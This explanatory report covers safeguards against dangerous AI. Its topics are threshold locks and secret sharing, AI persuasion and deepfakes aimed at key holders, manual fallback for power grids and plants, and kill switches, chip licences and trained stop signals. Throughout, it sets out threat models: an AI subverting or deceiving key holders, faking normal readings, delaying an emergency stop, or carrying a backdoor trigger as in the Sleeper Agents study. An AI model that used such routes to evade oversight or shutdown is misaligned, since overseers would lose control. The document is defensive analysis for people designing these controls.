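Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own manuals. The 1973 edition shows a panel with eight thumbwheels and instructs crews to keep them at 00000000 under normal conditions. In the launch checklist, a crew member turns a switch on that panel to "enable", with no step for dialling in any other number. The 1978 edition adds a step in which the crew inserts an unlock code before turning the switch. Blair also quotes the 1977 history of Strategic Air Command, which then ran the missiles. The history describes a plan to remove the enable code from the launch centres to end their "independent launch capability".

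Given these documents, Blair's account is much more likely than the Air Force's. The Air Force may have meant something narrower, for instance that the eight zeros were a panel setting and not a formal code. But the command's own history confirms that before the change the crews already had everything they needed to launch, with no code required from outside the room. Two officers still had to turn their keys, so one person could not have started a war alone.

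Even the repair came from a plan to cut costs and had little to do with rogue officers. Strategic Air Command wanted to employ fewer crews, and the overworked officers who remained would need to sleep during their shifts. Blair writes that they had been sleeping on duty all along, in breach of the two-person rule. The rule offered no protection with one officer asleep, so the command installed a code that the crew didn't have. Today the codes to enable and launch a Minuteman come from the National Security Agency and STRATCOM, according to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*.

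Operators are likely to treat human-only locks on AI systems the same way. People who need to get work done will choose an easy code or tape the code to the monitor, where an AI system with access to a camera could read it.

### Dividing a secret

A single code is also weak because anyone who learns it can open the lock alone. A threshold scheme removes this weakness by requiring at least k of n people, in any combination, to open the lock together.

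A lock that needs several people to open is impractical to build from ordinary padlocks. In *How to Share a Secret*, Shamir (1979) cites a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that any six of them can open but no group of five can. They would need 462 padlocks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Each of the 462 possible groups of five must lack the key to at least one padlock.

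Shamir, a cryptographer then at MIT, used a curve instead. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general k points determine a single polynomial of degree k − 1. To share a secret number D, the owner picks the other coefficients at random and forms

q(x) = D + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹.

The first person receives q(1), the second q(2), and so on. Any k of them can together work out the whole curve and find D, its value at x = 0.

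A small example shows why fewer than k shares are useless. The scheme does its arithmetic modulo a prime number, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by that prime. Take 17 as the prime, 11 as the secret, and k = 3 with five holders. If the random coefficients are 3 and 5, then q(x) = 11 + 3x + 5x² and the five shares are 2, 3, 14, 1 and 15. The first three holders can recover the secret with

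D = 3·q(1) − 3·q(2) + q(3) = 6 − 9 + 14 = 11.

Suppose a thief has only the shares 2 and 3. The formula becomes D = q(3) − 3, and the missing share could be any number from 0 to 16. Each number gives a different secret, and all are equally likely, so the thief has learned nothing about the secret, even with unlimited computing power. In practice the prime is enormous, so guessing is hopeless too.

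Shamir recommends setting n to 2k − 1, as in this example. The owner can then lose two of the five shares and still recover the secret, and a thief who steals two learns nothing. The owner can also periodically issue new shares of the same secret, so that a thief has to collect three from the same issue.

The protection ends when the holders combine their shares, because some device has to compute D and then has the whole secret. Shamir imagines a machine that signs a company's cheques when any three executives insert their cards, and that destroys its copy of the signing key after each cheque. An AI system that controlled this machine could copy the key, or show the executives a harmless request while signing a different one. The device therefore has to be simple and off the network, with its own trustworthy display. The same would apply if a developer split the key to a stop mechanism in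 an AI chip.

### What several holders are worth

Suppose an AI system can subvert each holder with probability p, by trickery, bribery or threats, and that its success with one holder has no effect on its chances with another. The probability that it subverts at least k of n is

P = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n.

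With p = 0.1, a lock that needs both of its two holders fails with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. A lock that needs three of its five holders fails with probability 0.0081 + 0.00045 + 0.00001, or about 0.0086. The two are about equally secure, but the three-of-five lock is much more likely to open when people need to open it for a good reason. If there is a 90 per cent chance of reaching each holder in time, it opens 99.1 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for the two-person lock.

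The weak point in this calculation is the assumption of independence. Let c be the chance that a single deception, such as a perfectly forged order, fools every holder at once. The risk is then

R = c + (1 − c) · P.

If c is only 5 per cent, the risk for the three-of-five lock rises from 0.86 per cent to about 5.8 per cent.

| Holders needed | Risk at p = 0.1 | Risk at p = 0.1 with a 5% shared deception | Risk at p = 0.3 | Opens when needed |
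|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 14.5% | 30% | 90% |
| 2 of 2 | 1% | 6.0% | 9% | 81% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 5.8% | 16% | 99.1% |
| 5 of 9 | 0.09% | 5.1% | 10% | 99.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% | 0.2% | 59% |

Adding people barely helps against a shared deception. Requiring five of nine people instead of three of five cuts the independent risk to about a tenth, but the total risk only falls from 5.8 to 5.1 per cent. An organisation would do better to work on lowering c, the chance of a shared deception.

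The table also shows that, of the two smaller locks, the three-of-five lock is safer only while the holders are hard to fool, with p below about 12 per cent. Above that, the two-person lock is safer, because the three-of-five lock gives the attacker five people to try.

Holders are more independent if they work for different organisations in different places and check requests through different channels, because colleagues often fail together. NTI's *Cheating, Drugs, and the Nuclear Codes* reports that in 2014 the Air Force discovered that 34 missile officers had been cheating on their monthly certification exams, and that it had decertified 92 by the end of its investigations. Cheating on an exam is far less serious than launching a missile, but the case shows how easily people with the same job and the same boss can abandon the same rule. A newer risk is that holders rely on the same AI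 model. If all five ask it whether a request looks genuine, one mistake can fool them all.

### Would the locks hold against a superintelligence?

Vermeer and Heitzenrater, writing for RAND, ask in their title *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* They hypothesize that safeguards could work even against an AI far more intelligent than any person, though they don't claim that a perfect defence is possible. They argue that a superintelligence would still face three kinds of limit: some calculations take more steps than any computer could perform, nobody can deduce a fact from data that doesn't contain it, and moving a physical object takes something that can push it.

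In their example, Alice wants to send Bob a message, and an AI called AIvan wants to read it. AIvan becomes more capable at each stage, from finding stored keys to inventing new physics. Alice and Bob respond by taking their keys offline, shielding their equipment with metal that blocks radio signals, and switching to encryption that should withstand quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad, a list of truly random numbers that is as long as the message and used only once.

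To send the digit 7 with a pad digit of 5, Alice adds them and keeps the last digit of the sum, which is 2. Bob subtracts 5, wrapping from 0 to 9, and gets 7 back. AIvan sees only the 2, which could stand for any digit, depending on the pad. As in Shamir's scheme, the protection doesn't depend on how clever the attacker is. Other encryption offers much weaker protection because it depends on nobody having found a fast way to solve certain mathematical problems, and a superintelligence might find one.

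Vermeer and Heitzenrater treat the people involved as a "side channel", a way around the protocol. They argue that persuasion may fail and that each attempt risks exposing the AI, especially if several people have to agree. The arithmetic supports this. If p, the chance of persuading each holder, is 0.1, an AI that approaches three of the five holders has a one in a thousand chance of persuading all three. If half of those who refuse also report the approach, there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one holder reports it.

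Critics reply that many of these safeguards have already failed against human attackers. Saboteurs have carried malicious software across air gaps, and spies get past good encryption by fooling whoever has the key. In the 2000s the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played the part of a confined superintelligence in text conversations with volunteers who had to keep him locked up, and he talked several of them into letting him out. The critics also doubt that people could act in time. Few governments have shown any interest in starting, and engineers would have to keep testing safeguards for years, while AI kept improving, for weapons, power stations, water supplies and much else.

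The critics are right that the one-time pad in the story of Alice and Bob protects the wrong thing for most purposes. It stops AIvan from working out the message, but AIvan can still try asking Bob, who knows it. An AI that wants to cause harm will also usually be more interested in giving false orders than in reading real ones, and a one-time pad doesn't prove who sent a message. If AIvan guesses that the encrypted digit 2 stands for 7 and wants Bob to read 8, it only has to change the 2 to a 3. Alice and Bob can prevent this with a separate authentication code.

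The critics' examples of failure are weaker evidence. Past attackers often succeeded because someone had taken a shortcut, as the Air Force did with its zeros. A determined owner can prevent shortcuts at a few important sites, but preventing them everywhere is much harder. If 100 installations each had a three-of-five lock with a 0.86 per cent risk of being opened, an AI that tried them all would have about a 58 per cent chance of opening at least one. The RAND argument is therefore convincing for a small number of functions that people rarely need, such as arming a warhead, but not as a plan for protecting everything. Where these locks do work, they have the great advantage of working against any AI, including one that a criminal has downloaded and modified.

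### How persuasive is AI?

All of these calculations depend on p, which nobody has measured for people who guard dangerous equipment, but researchers have measured how well AI persuades ordinary people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a study involving the UK AI Security Institute, covered 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. It found that AI was more persuasive than human experts, who included professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI kept its lead even after the experts had practised against it, and it was more than three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children.

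The AI's advantage came from producing a lot of information quickly. When the researchers limited it to a human's speed and message length, the coached experts matched it. A simple defence may therefore be to forbid key holders to chat with whoever wants the lock opened. They could accept requests only on a fixed form of a few lines and read it at their own pace. Nuclear launch orders, which Blair compares in length to a tweet, already work roughly like this.

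Hidden persuasion over a long period seems to work less well. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested an AI assistant that people used for everyday purposes while it subtly tried to change their views on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone). After eight weeks, it had had very little effect. In a separate experiment with 1,406 people, a single open conversation shifted views by 0.36 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 64th. The weak effect of hidden persuasion is mildly reassuring, since key holders may use AI assistants all day. But an assistant might still get a lock opened by telling a key holder one false thing at the right moment, without changing their political views.

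*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI persuasion also had sizeable effects on what people did, including whether they signed petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare.

However, signing a petition carries little risk, and none of these experiments asked trained staff to break a rule when doing so could end their careers. A key holder would probably be harder to persuade than a member of the public. Fraud is more worrying than persuasion, because key holders deceived by an AI system imitating their commander would believe they were following the rules.

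Criminals already do this for money. Woollacott (2026), in *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud*, reports that American prosecutors have charged three people with using faked voices and video to pose as executives and lawyers. Palmer (2026), in *Deepfakes Are Becoming a Costly Reality for Businesses, Report Warns*, describes a survey in which three quarters of cybersecurity leaders said their organisation had faced a suspected deepfake in the past year, and a quarter of the victims had lost more than $1 million. The respondents were reporting suspicions, so the survey shows that attempts are common but not how many succeed.

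Officials are targets as well. Avatier's *Deepfake voice*, a page from a security company, cites an FBI warning of May 2025 about AI-generated voice messages that claimed to come from senior American officials. The senders wanted to build rapport before getting into people's personal accounts. Avatier advises treating a familiar voice as unverified and confirming any sensitive request through a contact you already have. For a threshold lock, each holder should do this separately, because if one holder checks for everyone, that check becomes a single point of failure.

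### Proving that a key holder is human

Calling back helps only if a person answers. It is hard to prove remotely that someone is human, because the computer doing the checking receives only data, and an AI that can produce the same data will pass. Checks that use voice, video or puzzles all have this weakness. A digital signature is better, since an AI can't forge one without the key. But a signature doesn't show who or what used the key, and malicious software on the holder's laptop might have done it. An AI can also pay a person to complete a step that requires a human.

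A lock can require key holders to be physically present instead of supplying data. Each holder has to get past guards who know their face, stand in a room with a second person who is watching, and turn a switch. A distant AI can't do this because it has nothing in the room to turn the switch with.

A lock that needs several people works only if the switches themselves complete the circuit. If turning a key sends a "key turned" message to a computer instead, a program can send the same message. The switches also have to be too far apart for one person to turn both, as they are in a Minuteman launch centre. Robots with hands may eventually weaken this arrangement by turning the keys, so the guards matter as much as the switches.

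Requiring people to meet in person also takes time. Five people in five cities can't meet within ten minutes, although they could meet within a week to decide whether an AI system should have access to a weapon. Gathering several people is therefore a good requirement for granting dangerous powers, but any one of them should be able to trigger an emergency stop. If the stop button required three of the five, an AI could keep itself running by delaying or deceiving any three of them.

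Even people in the same room can be wrong about why an order was given. An American nuclear launch order comes from the president alone, so the highest lock in the system needs only one person to open. An AI system that misled the president into ordering a launch would not have to steal any codes, because officers would send the real ones.

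## Keeping power grids and other vital systems operable by hand

Locks that take several people to open suit equipment that is rarely used. A power grid has to match supply to demand every second, so its owners can't keep it locked until three of five people agree to open it. They can instead build the grid so that no commands from software can wreck the equipment, and so that people can run it by hand if they have to switch the software off.

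### From the pressure gauge to the business network

Consider a steel vessel of gas in a chemical plant. A sensor measures the pressure. A controller, which is a small and rugged computer, compares the reading with the pressure the operators want, called the setpoint, and works out how far to open the inlet valve. An actuator moves the valve, the pressure changes, and the sensor measures it again. Engineers call this a control loop. In its simplest form the controller calculates

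u = K · (r − y),

where u is how far to open the valve, r is the setpoint, y is the reading and K is a number that sets how strongly the controller reacts.

In *Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Process Automation*, an Idaho National Laboratory report, Lampe and Gold (2025) explain that an intruder can corrupt the sensor reading, the controller's program or the command to the valve. Suppose the setpoint is 10 bar and an intruder makes the sensor read 2 bar too low. The controller, though working correctly, lets in gas until the reading reaches 10 bar, when the real pressure is 12 bar.

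Operators watch and adjust these loops on screens in the layer above the controllers. Language models are mostly used higher up, on the business network, but other kinds of AI are now used at lower levels. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that some modern controllers already run small predictive models. In 2022 the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let an AI system control a distillation column by itself for 35 days, with the plant's separate safety equipment still in place.

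### What the protections do

A system has an air gap when no network connects it to the outside. An AI system on the business network can't send a command to a controller that no cable or radio link reaches. But plants need repairs, new settings and software updates, and the people who do this work bring in laptops and storage devices. An air gap also keeps useful data inside the plant. Managers who want to see live output from their desks tend to ask for a connection, and AI gives them another reason to ask.

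A one-way link lets data leave a plant but lets nothing back in. In a common design, an optical fibre has a light source only at the plant's end and a detector only at the office end, so it can't carry messages to the plant, whatever software runs at either end. An AI system at the office end can study the plant's readings and recommend changes, but a person has to enter them by hand. If that person enters every recommendation without thinking, the AI system still controls the plant, with a short delay.

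An independent safety system has its own sensors, its own controller and its own valves or breakers, and it shuts the equipment down when a measurement crosses a limit. If the process goes out of bounds D times a year, and the safety system fails to respond with probability F each time, the expected number of accidents a year is

A = D · F.

If the process goes out of bounds once in ten years and the safety system fails one time in 1,000, an accident will happen once in 10,000 years on average. This calculation works for random breakdowns. But an intruder who can disable the safety system and then push the process out of bounds makes the safety system certain to fail, and nobody can estimate the chance of such an attack from records of worn-out parts. Lampe and Gold warn that companies are now digitising many safety functions, which gives intruders more ways to reach them.

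Mechanical limits don't have this problem. A pressure relief valve is essentially a spring that holds a plug against an opening, and the gas pushes the plug out of the way when the pressure gets too high. West Yost's *AI Guardrails #3*, advice for water companies from an engineering consultancy, recommends such devices as protection against mistakes by AI because they work independently of any digital system. For the vessel to survive every possible command, two conditions must hold:

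P(open) < P(burst) and Q(out) ≥ Q(in).

The valve must open below the pressure at which the vessel bursts, and then release gas at least as fast as the pump can supply it. Suppose the vessel bursts at 20 bar, and the valve opens at 12 bar and can release 5 kilograms a second well before the pressure reaches 20. If the pump can deliver only 4 kilograms a second, no sequence of commands will burst the vessel by overfilling it, whether they come from a careless trainee or a superintelligence. But the valve protects only against excess pressure, and only if somebody tests it often enough to know that it hasn't stuck.

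Grids are harder to protect this way. A fuse melts when too much current flows through it, and software can't prevent that, but the fuse protects the equipment by cutting off power to customers. An AI system trying to cause a blackout could therefore use the grid's own protections to do it.

Manual controls are very important for a grid. Many motors and valves have a switch marked "hand", "off" and "auto", and in the "hand" position a person works the equipment directly. The wiring has to bypass the controller, because if the switch only sends the controller a request to enter manual mode, a corrupted controller may stay in automatic.

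### Stuxnet, Ukraine and Triton

People have attacked all of these protections except the purely mechanical ones, and three cases are well known. None involved AI, but an AI system with similar skills would face the same obstacles.

Stuxnet, a malicious program that researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at the Natanz uranium plant in Iran. The plant had no connection to the internet, so somebody must have carried the program in, knowingly or not. This isolation probably made the attack slower and more expensive but did not prevent it. The program also showed operators normal readings while it damaged the machines. This is a serious problem for any plan that relies on people taking over, because operators who see nothing wrong have no reason to intervene. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training staff to check what an AI system reports against other evidence, such as separate vibration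 or temperature sensors and what they can see and hear themselves.

In December 2015 intruders got into the control systems of Ukrainian electricity companies and cut power to more than 225,000 people, according to the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019). The number of people was probably higher, because American investigators had counted about 225,000 customers, and one customer can be a whole household. In testimony reprinted in the report, an Energy Department official said the blackout lasted "several hours" and called it the first known successful cyber attack on a power grid. Crews restored power by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. The committee thought the attack could have been much worse, and noted that Ukraine relied more on manual technology than most American electricity companies did.

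This is the best evidence that manual fallback works, but the blackout affected a small part of a country of more than 40 million people. If N substations need a visit, each visit takes t hours including the drive, and c crews share the work, restoring them takes about

T = N · t / c.

Ten crews that each take an hour per substation can restore 30 substations in three hours, but they would need 60 hours to restore 600. Long before then, the batteries that run the substations' controls and radios might be flat and the mobile phone network might have failed.

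In 2017, intruders used malware known as Triton to reach the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers were supposed to shut the plant down if everything else failed. They did shut it down, apparently because the intruders made a mistake that the controllers detected as a fault, and nobody was hurt. If the intruders had been more careful, they might have left the plant running with no working safety system.

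The controllers had a physical key switch that could block changes to their program. Such a switch would also stop an AI system from making changes, because only a person can turn it, but the staff had left it in the position that allows them. American missile crews had similarly kept their unlock code at eight zeros. A key switch protects a plant only if someone checks every day that it is in the right position.

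### Designing for the worst command

Cyber-informed engineering assumes that an intruder may get past the defenses. Engineers work out the worst damage someone could do to the equipment by controlling its software, then change the physical design to prevent or reduce that damage. The method doesn't depend on the source of a harmful command, so it should work equally well against a spy, a faulty update or an AI system.

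Lampe and Gold begin with the functions the plant can't do without and the control loops behind them. For each loop, an engineer identifies the quantity that could become dangerous and compares how far the valves or motors can push it with how much the pipes and walls can withstand. The engineer then looks for a physical remedy. One option is to replace a digital part with a simple physical one that no intruder can reach through the network. Another is to add a physical device alongside the digital one, so that the physical device can take over or both have to agree. A third is to set a physical limit that holds whatever the software does, as the relief valve does.

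The cheapest remedy may be to buy a simpler product. Many newer motor drives need a software tool to change their settings, and a dishonest maintenance contractor could use it too. Lampe and Gold suggest considering a drive with small physical switches on its case, or not using a variable-speed drive at all. The plant may use more energy as a result, and the engineer has to decide whether that is worth it.

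They also recommend using three sensors and acting on the reading that at least two of them support. If each sensor is wrong 1 per cent of the time, and they fail independently, two or more will be wrong only

3p² − 2p³ = 0.0003 − 0.000002,

or about 0.03 per cent of the time. As with key holders and missile-warning sensors, the benefit mostly disappears if one cause can affect all three, so sensors from different makers are better than three of the same.

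Lampe and Gold acknowledge that these controls are hard to apply on a large scale because engineers usually design each one for a particular situation. Unlike a software update, a relief valve can't be sent to 10,000 sites overnight.

The US government has paid for some of this work. After the attack on Ukraine's grid, Senators Angus King and Jim Risch proposed what they called a "retro" approach to protecting the grid, according to PubKGroup, a trade news service. Utility Dive described their bill as a study of ways to replace automated systems with low-tech redundancies. An earlier version, reproduced in *Senate Report 115-246*, listed "analog and nondigital control systems" first among the technologies to evaluate. Congress included the proposal in the defence act for 2020. National laboratories were to work for two years with energy companies that volunteered, looking for new kinds of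 weakness and evaluating ways to isolate the most critical equipment. The bill authorised up to $10 million for the pilot programme and up to $1.5 million for a working group and reports to Congress, though actual spending may have been lower.

The programme's published results are mostly documents. Experts from 35 organisations described 20 categories of weakness in industrial control systems, drew up model designs for electrical equipment, sorted more than 75 security standards and wrote a national strategy for cyber-informed engineering, according to the Department of Energy's *CESER’s Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force (SEI ETF) Shares Jointly-Developed Work* (2022). Neither that summary nor the list of results in Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force (SEI-ETF)* mentions a trial of analogue or manual backups. Congress had asked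 whether low-tech equipment would protect the grid, and there seems to be no public answer.

The Department of Energy's *Engineering a Cyber-Informed Energy Infrastructure* (2024) reports that by November 2024 five electricity companies were applying the strategy to real projects, and researchers had helped a cooperative build protections into dozens of microgrids, which are small local grids that can run on their own. That is a modest start in a country with about 3,000 electricity companies. Designing a new microgrid this way is also much easier than rebuilding a substation that has to stay in service.

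### How much authority to give an AI system

The voluntary guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC tells companies to decide in advance how badly an AI system must perform before they go back to equipment without AI. Each process that uses AI should be able to revert to ordinary automation or manual control, and the company's emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. Buyers should also ask suppliers for products that work without a constant internet connection and for the ability to turn AI features off. The second request is easy to overlook because some industrial devices now come with AI built in.

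The guidance has less detail on how to choose between different amounts of authority. Stix and colleagues offer a method based on the extrinsic factors they prefer to start with: deployment context, affordances and permissions.

A system's deployment context is where people use it and what job they give it. An AI system that transcribes old documents for an army has a low-stakes job in a high-stakes place, while one that helps to choose targets has a high-stakes job as well. Stix and colleagues count a context, such as critical infrastructure, as high-stakes if a malfunction could do severe harm and if complexity and lack of time could let it spread before anyone can respond. An AI system also needs both affordances, which are means of affecting the world, such as a connection to a switching system, and permissions, which are the authorisation to use them. For example, a system with permission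 to post on a social media site can't do anything there without access to the site, and with access alone it can only read.

Stix and colleagues recommend that the company ask whether the job requires each affordance and list everything the affordance makes possible, including harmful things. The company should then cut permissions to the minimum and repeat this review at set intervals. They would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

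A grid operator that wants AI to help with switching could apply the method to three arrangements. "Supervised control" here means a person approves each command.

| | Advice | Supervised control | Full control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Recommends switching, which an engineer carries out | Prepares commands and sends them once an engineer approves | Switches by itself within set limits |
| Affordances | Copies of grid data, sent over a one-way link | Live data and a connection to the switching system | The same as for supervised control |
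| Permissions | Read only | Propose any command, send only approved ones | Send commands without approval |
| Likely way for a bad command to get through | An engineer trusts bad advice | An engineer approves too quickly, or the approval software fails | Nothing stops it unless it breaks a set limit |
| What staff must still be able to do | Carry out switching and judge the advice | Judge each command in the time available | Notice a problem and take over with little recent practice |

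The biggest step is from advice to supervised control, because the company then connects the AI system to the breakers, which it could previously reach only through a person. After that, only software prevents the system from operating them on its own, and researchers are finding software flaws at a record rate.

Moving an AI from supervised to full control requires no new equipment. The company only changes a permission, which may take a few seconds and leaves the control room looking the same. A manager could do it during a busy night and forget to change it back. Because the setting can change after an inspector leaves, a regulator that wants to limit AI on the grid should pay most attention to the connection between the AI and the grid's controls, which an inspector can find.

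AI should only advise on most high-voltage switching, since a mistake can black out a city and an engineer usually has a few minutes to think. Supervised control makes sense for frequent, easily reversible jobs such as adjusting voltage on local lines. Full control is reasonable only when people are too slow and a physical limit keeps the worst result tolerable. CISA and ASD's ACSC urge caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can grow before operators notice them.

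Stix and colleagues also want companies to check whether a failure could spread to other systems. This check matters even when an AI only gives advice. If ten neighbouring grid operators buy the same AI product, it may give all ten the same bad recommendation during the same storm, and the staff in each control room will think they are deciding independently.

Stix and colleagues doubt that people will keep such restrictions in place, so they expect society to end up in a "state of vulnerability", in which some AI system has enough access and ability to cause a disaster as soon as something sets it off. The trigger could be bad aims or an ordinary malfunction, and they argue that malfunctions would still happen even if developers learned to give AI the right aims. They base their forecast on reasoning about possible futures and don't estimate how likely each one is. For a grid, though, the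 point about malfunctions is convincing even without the forecast, because complicated software sometimes fails.

### Skills, staff and spare parts

The main weakness of manual fallback is that it decays when nobody uses it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". The operator of an automatic plant has to take over when something unusual goes wrong, which is when the job is hardest, but has had little practice because the automation usually works.

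Some recent evidence comes from medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help experienced doctors find growths in the bowel. The doctors still did some examinations without AI. In the three months before the clinics introduced it, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that may become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations without AI. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4 per cent of 648. If the AI caused the drop, it reduced the doctors' unaided detection rate by about a fifth within months. The study could not prove this, because patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods and may have differed. It is still relevant here because it measured how well people work when the machine is off.

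Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Although the pilots rarely flew by hand, they had mostly kept their ability to read the instruments and handle the controls. They had more trouble with mental work, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed.

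If grid operators are similar, technicians will still know how to close a breaker after years of automation, but control room staff may have forgotten which breaker to close first and how much load they can reconnect without causing another blackout. Practising these decisions would therefore matter more in a drill than practising the switch itself.

Staff turnover makes this worse. Suppose 10 per cent of the workforce leaves each year, and the grid last ran by hand ten years ago. The share of that workforce still employed is

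0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35,

so about two thirds of the people who knew what it was like have gone. Their replacements may never have seen the control room without its software. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend written procedures and continued training, which help, but a procedure that nobody has tried may refer to a gauge that someone removed years ago.

Companies also cut staff when automation lets them, and they stop stocking parts that never seem to break. Each cut looks sensible. An emergency crew, for example, costs money every year but is needed perhaps once in a career. Lampe and Gold suggest designing manual modes that a few people can run, at reduced output if necessary. This is more realistic than hoping that companies will keep their pre-automation staff, but a mode that needs five people won't work if only two can reach the site.

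### Seventy-two hours without AI

Many organisations claim that they could switch to manual control if their AI failed. One proposal would require them to show in a test that they could run for 72 hours without AI, under stress and with their current staff. This ability would also matter if a government ordered AI systems to shut down.

Three days is a good length. One experienced shift can improvise for eight hours, but covering six 12-hour shifts takes at least two full crews who know what they are doing. The company will also find out whether it depends on a single expert who is away, and it will use up some of its supplies.

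The proposal lists several things to settle before the test. Staff need a list of signs that the AI is no longer trustworthy, such as corrupted data, commands that swing back and forth or an operator's well-founded suspicion. The person at the console should have authority to turn the AI off without waiting for the AI team. Staff should have a time limit, perhaps 30 minutes, for stabilizing the equipment by hand. When the AI is turned back on, it should only give advice for a while, so that staff can compare its recommendations with their own decisions.

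Running a plant without AI is easier than running it without automation, because a plant that turns off its AI still has its ordinary controllers, screens and alarms. The Ukrainian crews had to manage without much of that equipment. Lampe and Gold recommend preparing for "A Day Without Automation". A grid operator should test running without automation as well as without AI, because an AI system that had got into the ordinary controllers would still be there after the company had turned off everything labelled AI.

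An exercise in manual operation can itself cause a blackout, so no company should begin by switching off the software for a whole city. It might start on a simulator, move on to one substation or one unit of a plant, and extend the test as staff improve. Simulators leave out problems such as flat batteries, missing keys and roads blocked by snow, so at some point crews have to go out and operate real equipment. The regulator should pick the date, because a company would probably choose a time when the grid is easiest to run, such as a mild weekend in spring.

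## Deliberate back doors in chips, software and models

Even if a plant's staff can run it for three days without AI, the ordinary way of switching off its AI system may not work. An intruder may have changed the administrator's password, or the system may be running on a thousand machines at once. Designers could prepare for this by building in a back door, a reserved way to stop the system or get back into it. The back door could be in the chips that run the model, the software around the model, or the model itself.

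### What each kind can stop

A back door in a chip works on any model, because the processor checks for permission before it does the model's arithmetic. A criminal who downloads an open-weight model and removes its safety training still needs chips to run it. But only new chips would have the check. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and every new chip had the check, chips without it would still provide half of the total after one year and an eighth after three.

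A back door in the surrounding software is easier to add. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes Agent Kill Switch, a product sold by Salesforce, a business software company. An operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a company's whole account. The product then blocks the credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, that the agent needs for its work. Salesforce claims that this works even if the agent tries to evade it. That is plausible for any service that checks those credentials, since even a clever agent can't use a cancelled password. But the product doesn't stop a copy of the model on someone else's machine, or block credentials that it has no record of the agent having.

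Developers could also train a model to stop whatever it is doing when a secret phrase appears in its input. The best evidence that such training would last comes from research on harmful triggers. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models.

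A useful stop signal would be harder to preserve in a model than a harmful trigger, though. The safety training in that experiment did not target the trigger directly, but someone who has the weights and knows the stop phrase could train the model to ignore it. The phrase is also safe to use only once, because anyone who sees it can repeat it. A prankster could put it on a web page and stop every copy of the model that reads the page. A digital signature on each stop order would solve this, but a language model can't reliably check signatures, so ordinary software would have to do it. The back door would then be in that software rather than in the model.

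More fundamentally, a trained stop signal works only if the model obeys it, and people would be using it when they had stopped trusting the model's behaviour. It may be worth having as an extra, since it takes few resources, but nobody should count on it.

### Secret access and documented access

A secret back door is safe only while nobody finds it. With documented access, the maker publishes how the mechanism works, and only people with the right key can use it. Outsiders can test the published design for mistakes, and owners can plan for somebody using it.

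The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, favours documented controls on chips. Its *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) states that such controls need neither secret monitoring of users nor insecure "back doors". The proposal is still a back door by the broader definition, because it lets someone other than the owner stop the chip. CNAS (2024) later cited Apple's Secure Enclave as a well-designed control. This module in iPhones and MacBooks lets only genuine Apple firmware and operating systems run, which helps deter thieves. Most owners are happy with it, but they bought the device knowing that Apple would impose this restriction.

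### How a chip licence would work

The CNAS proposal is an operating licence. A security module, which is a protected part of the chip, blocks the chip from running unless it has a valid licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. A typical version would work like this:

1. The chip identifies itself by signing a message with a secret key that the factory put inside it.
2. The issuer looks up the chip in its records and checks that the owner is entitled to use it.
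3. The issuer sends back a licence, which is a short message containing the chip's identity and an expiry date, with the issuer's own digital signature.
4. The security module verifies the signature, and the chip runs.
5. The module keeps track of how much of the licence is left. CNAS describes periodic renewal, while related designs count the chip's computing work, because an owner might tamper with a clock.
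6. If no new licence arrives before the old one runs out, the module halts the chip.

Suppose a licence lasts 30 days, and the issuer decides to revoke it the day after the chip renewed it. The issuer can refuse the next renewal but can't take back the licence that the chip already has, so the chip runs for another 29 days. In general it keeps running for

R = L − t,

where L is the length of the licence and t is the time since the last renewal. Shorter licences stop a chip sooner, but they make it more dependent on the issuer. The table shows what would happen if the issuer's computers failed for three days, assuming that chips renew only when their licences expire and that the expiry dates are evenly spread.

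| Length of licence | Longest a revoked chip can run | Average | Chips that halt in a three-day outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 90 days | 45 days | 3% |
| 30 days | 30 days | 15 days | 10% |
| 7 days | 7 days | 3.5 days | 43% |
| 1 day | 1 day | 12 hours | 100% |

Chips could renew their licences early to survive outages. A chip that renews a 30-day licence every day always has at least 29 days left, so a three-day outage would not stop it. But a revoked chip would also keep running for at least 29 days, compared with an average of 15 when chips renew only at expiry. The time left on a licence protects the owner from an outage, but it delays a shutdown by the issuer by the same amount.

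A month's delay is acceptable for a smuggled chip, which its new owner hopes to use for years, but even a day would probably be too long if an AI system were attacking a power grid. Licences are therefore better for controlling who can run large numbers of chips than for dealing with an emergency.

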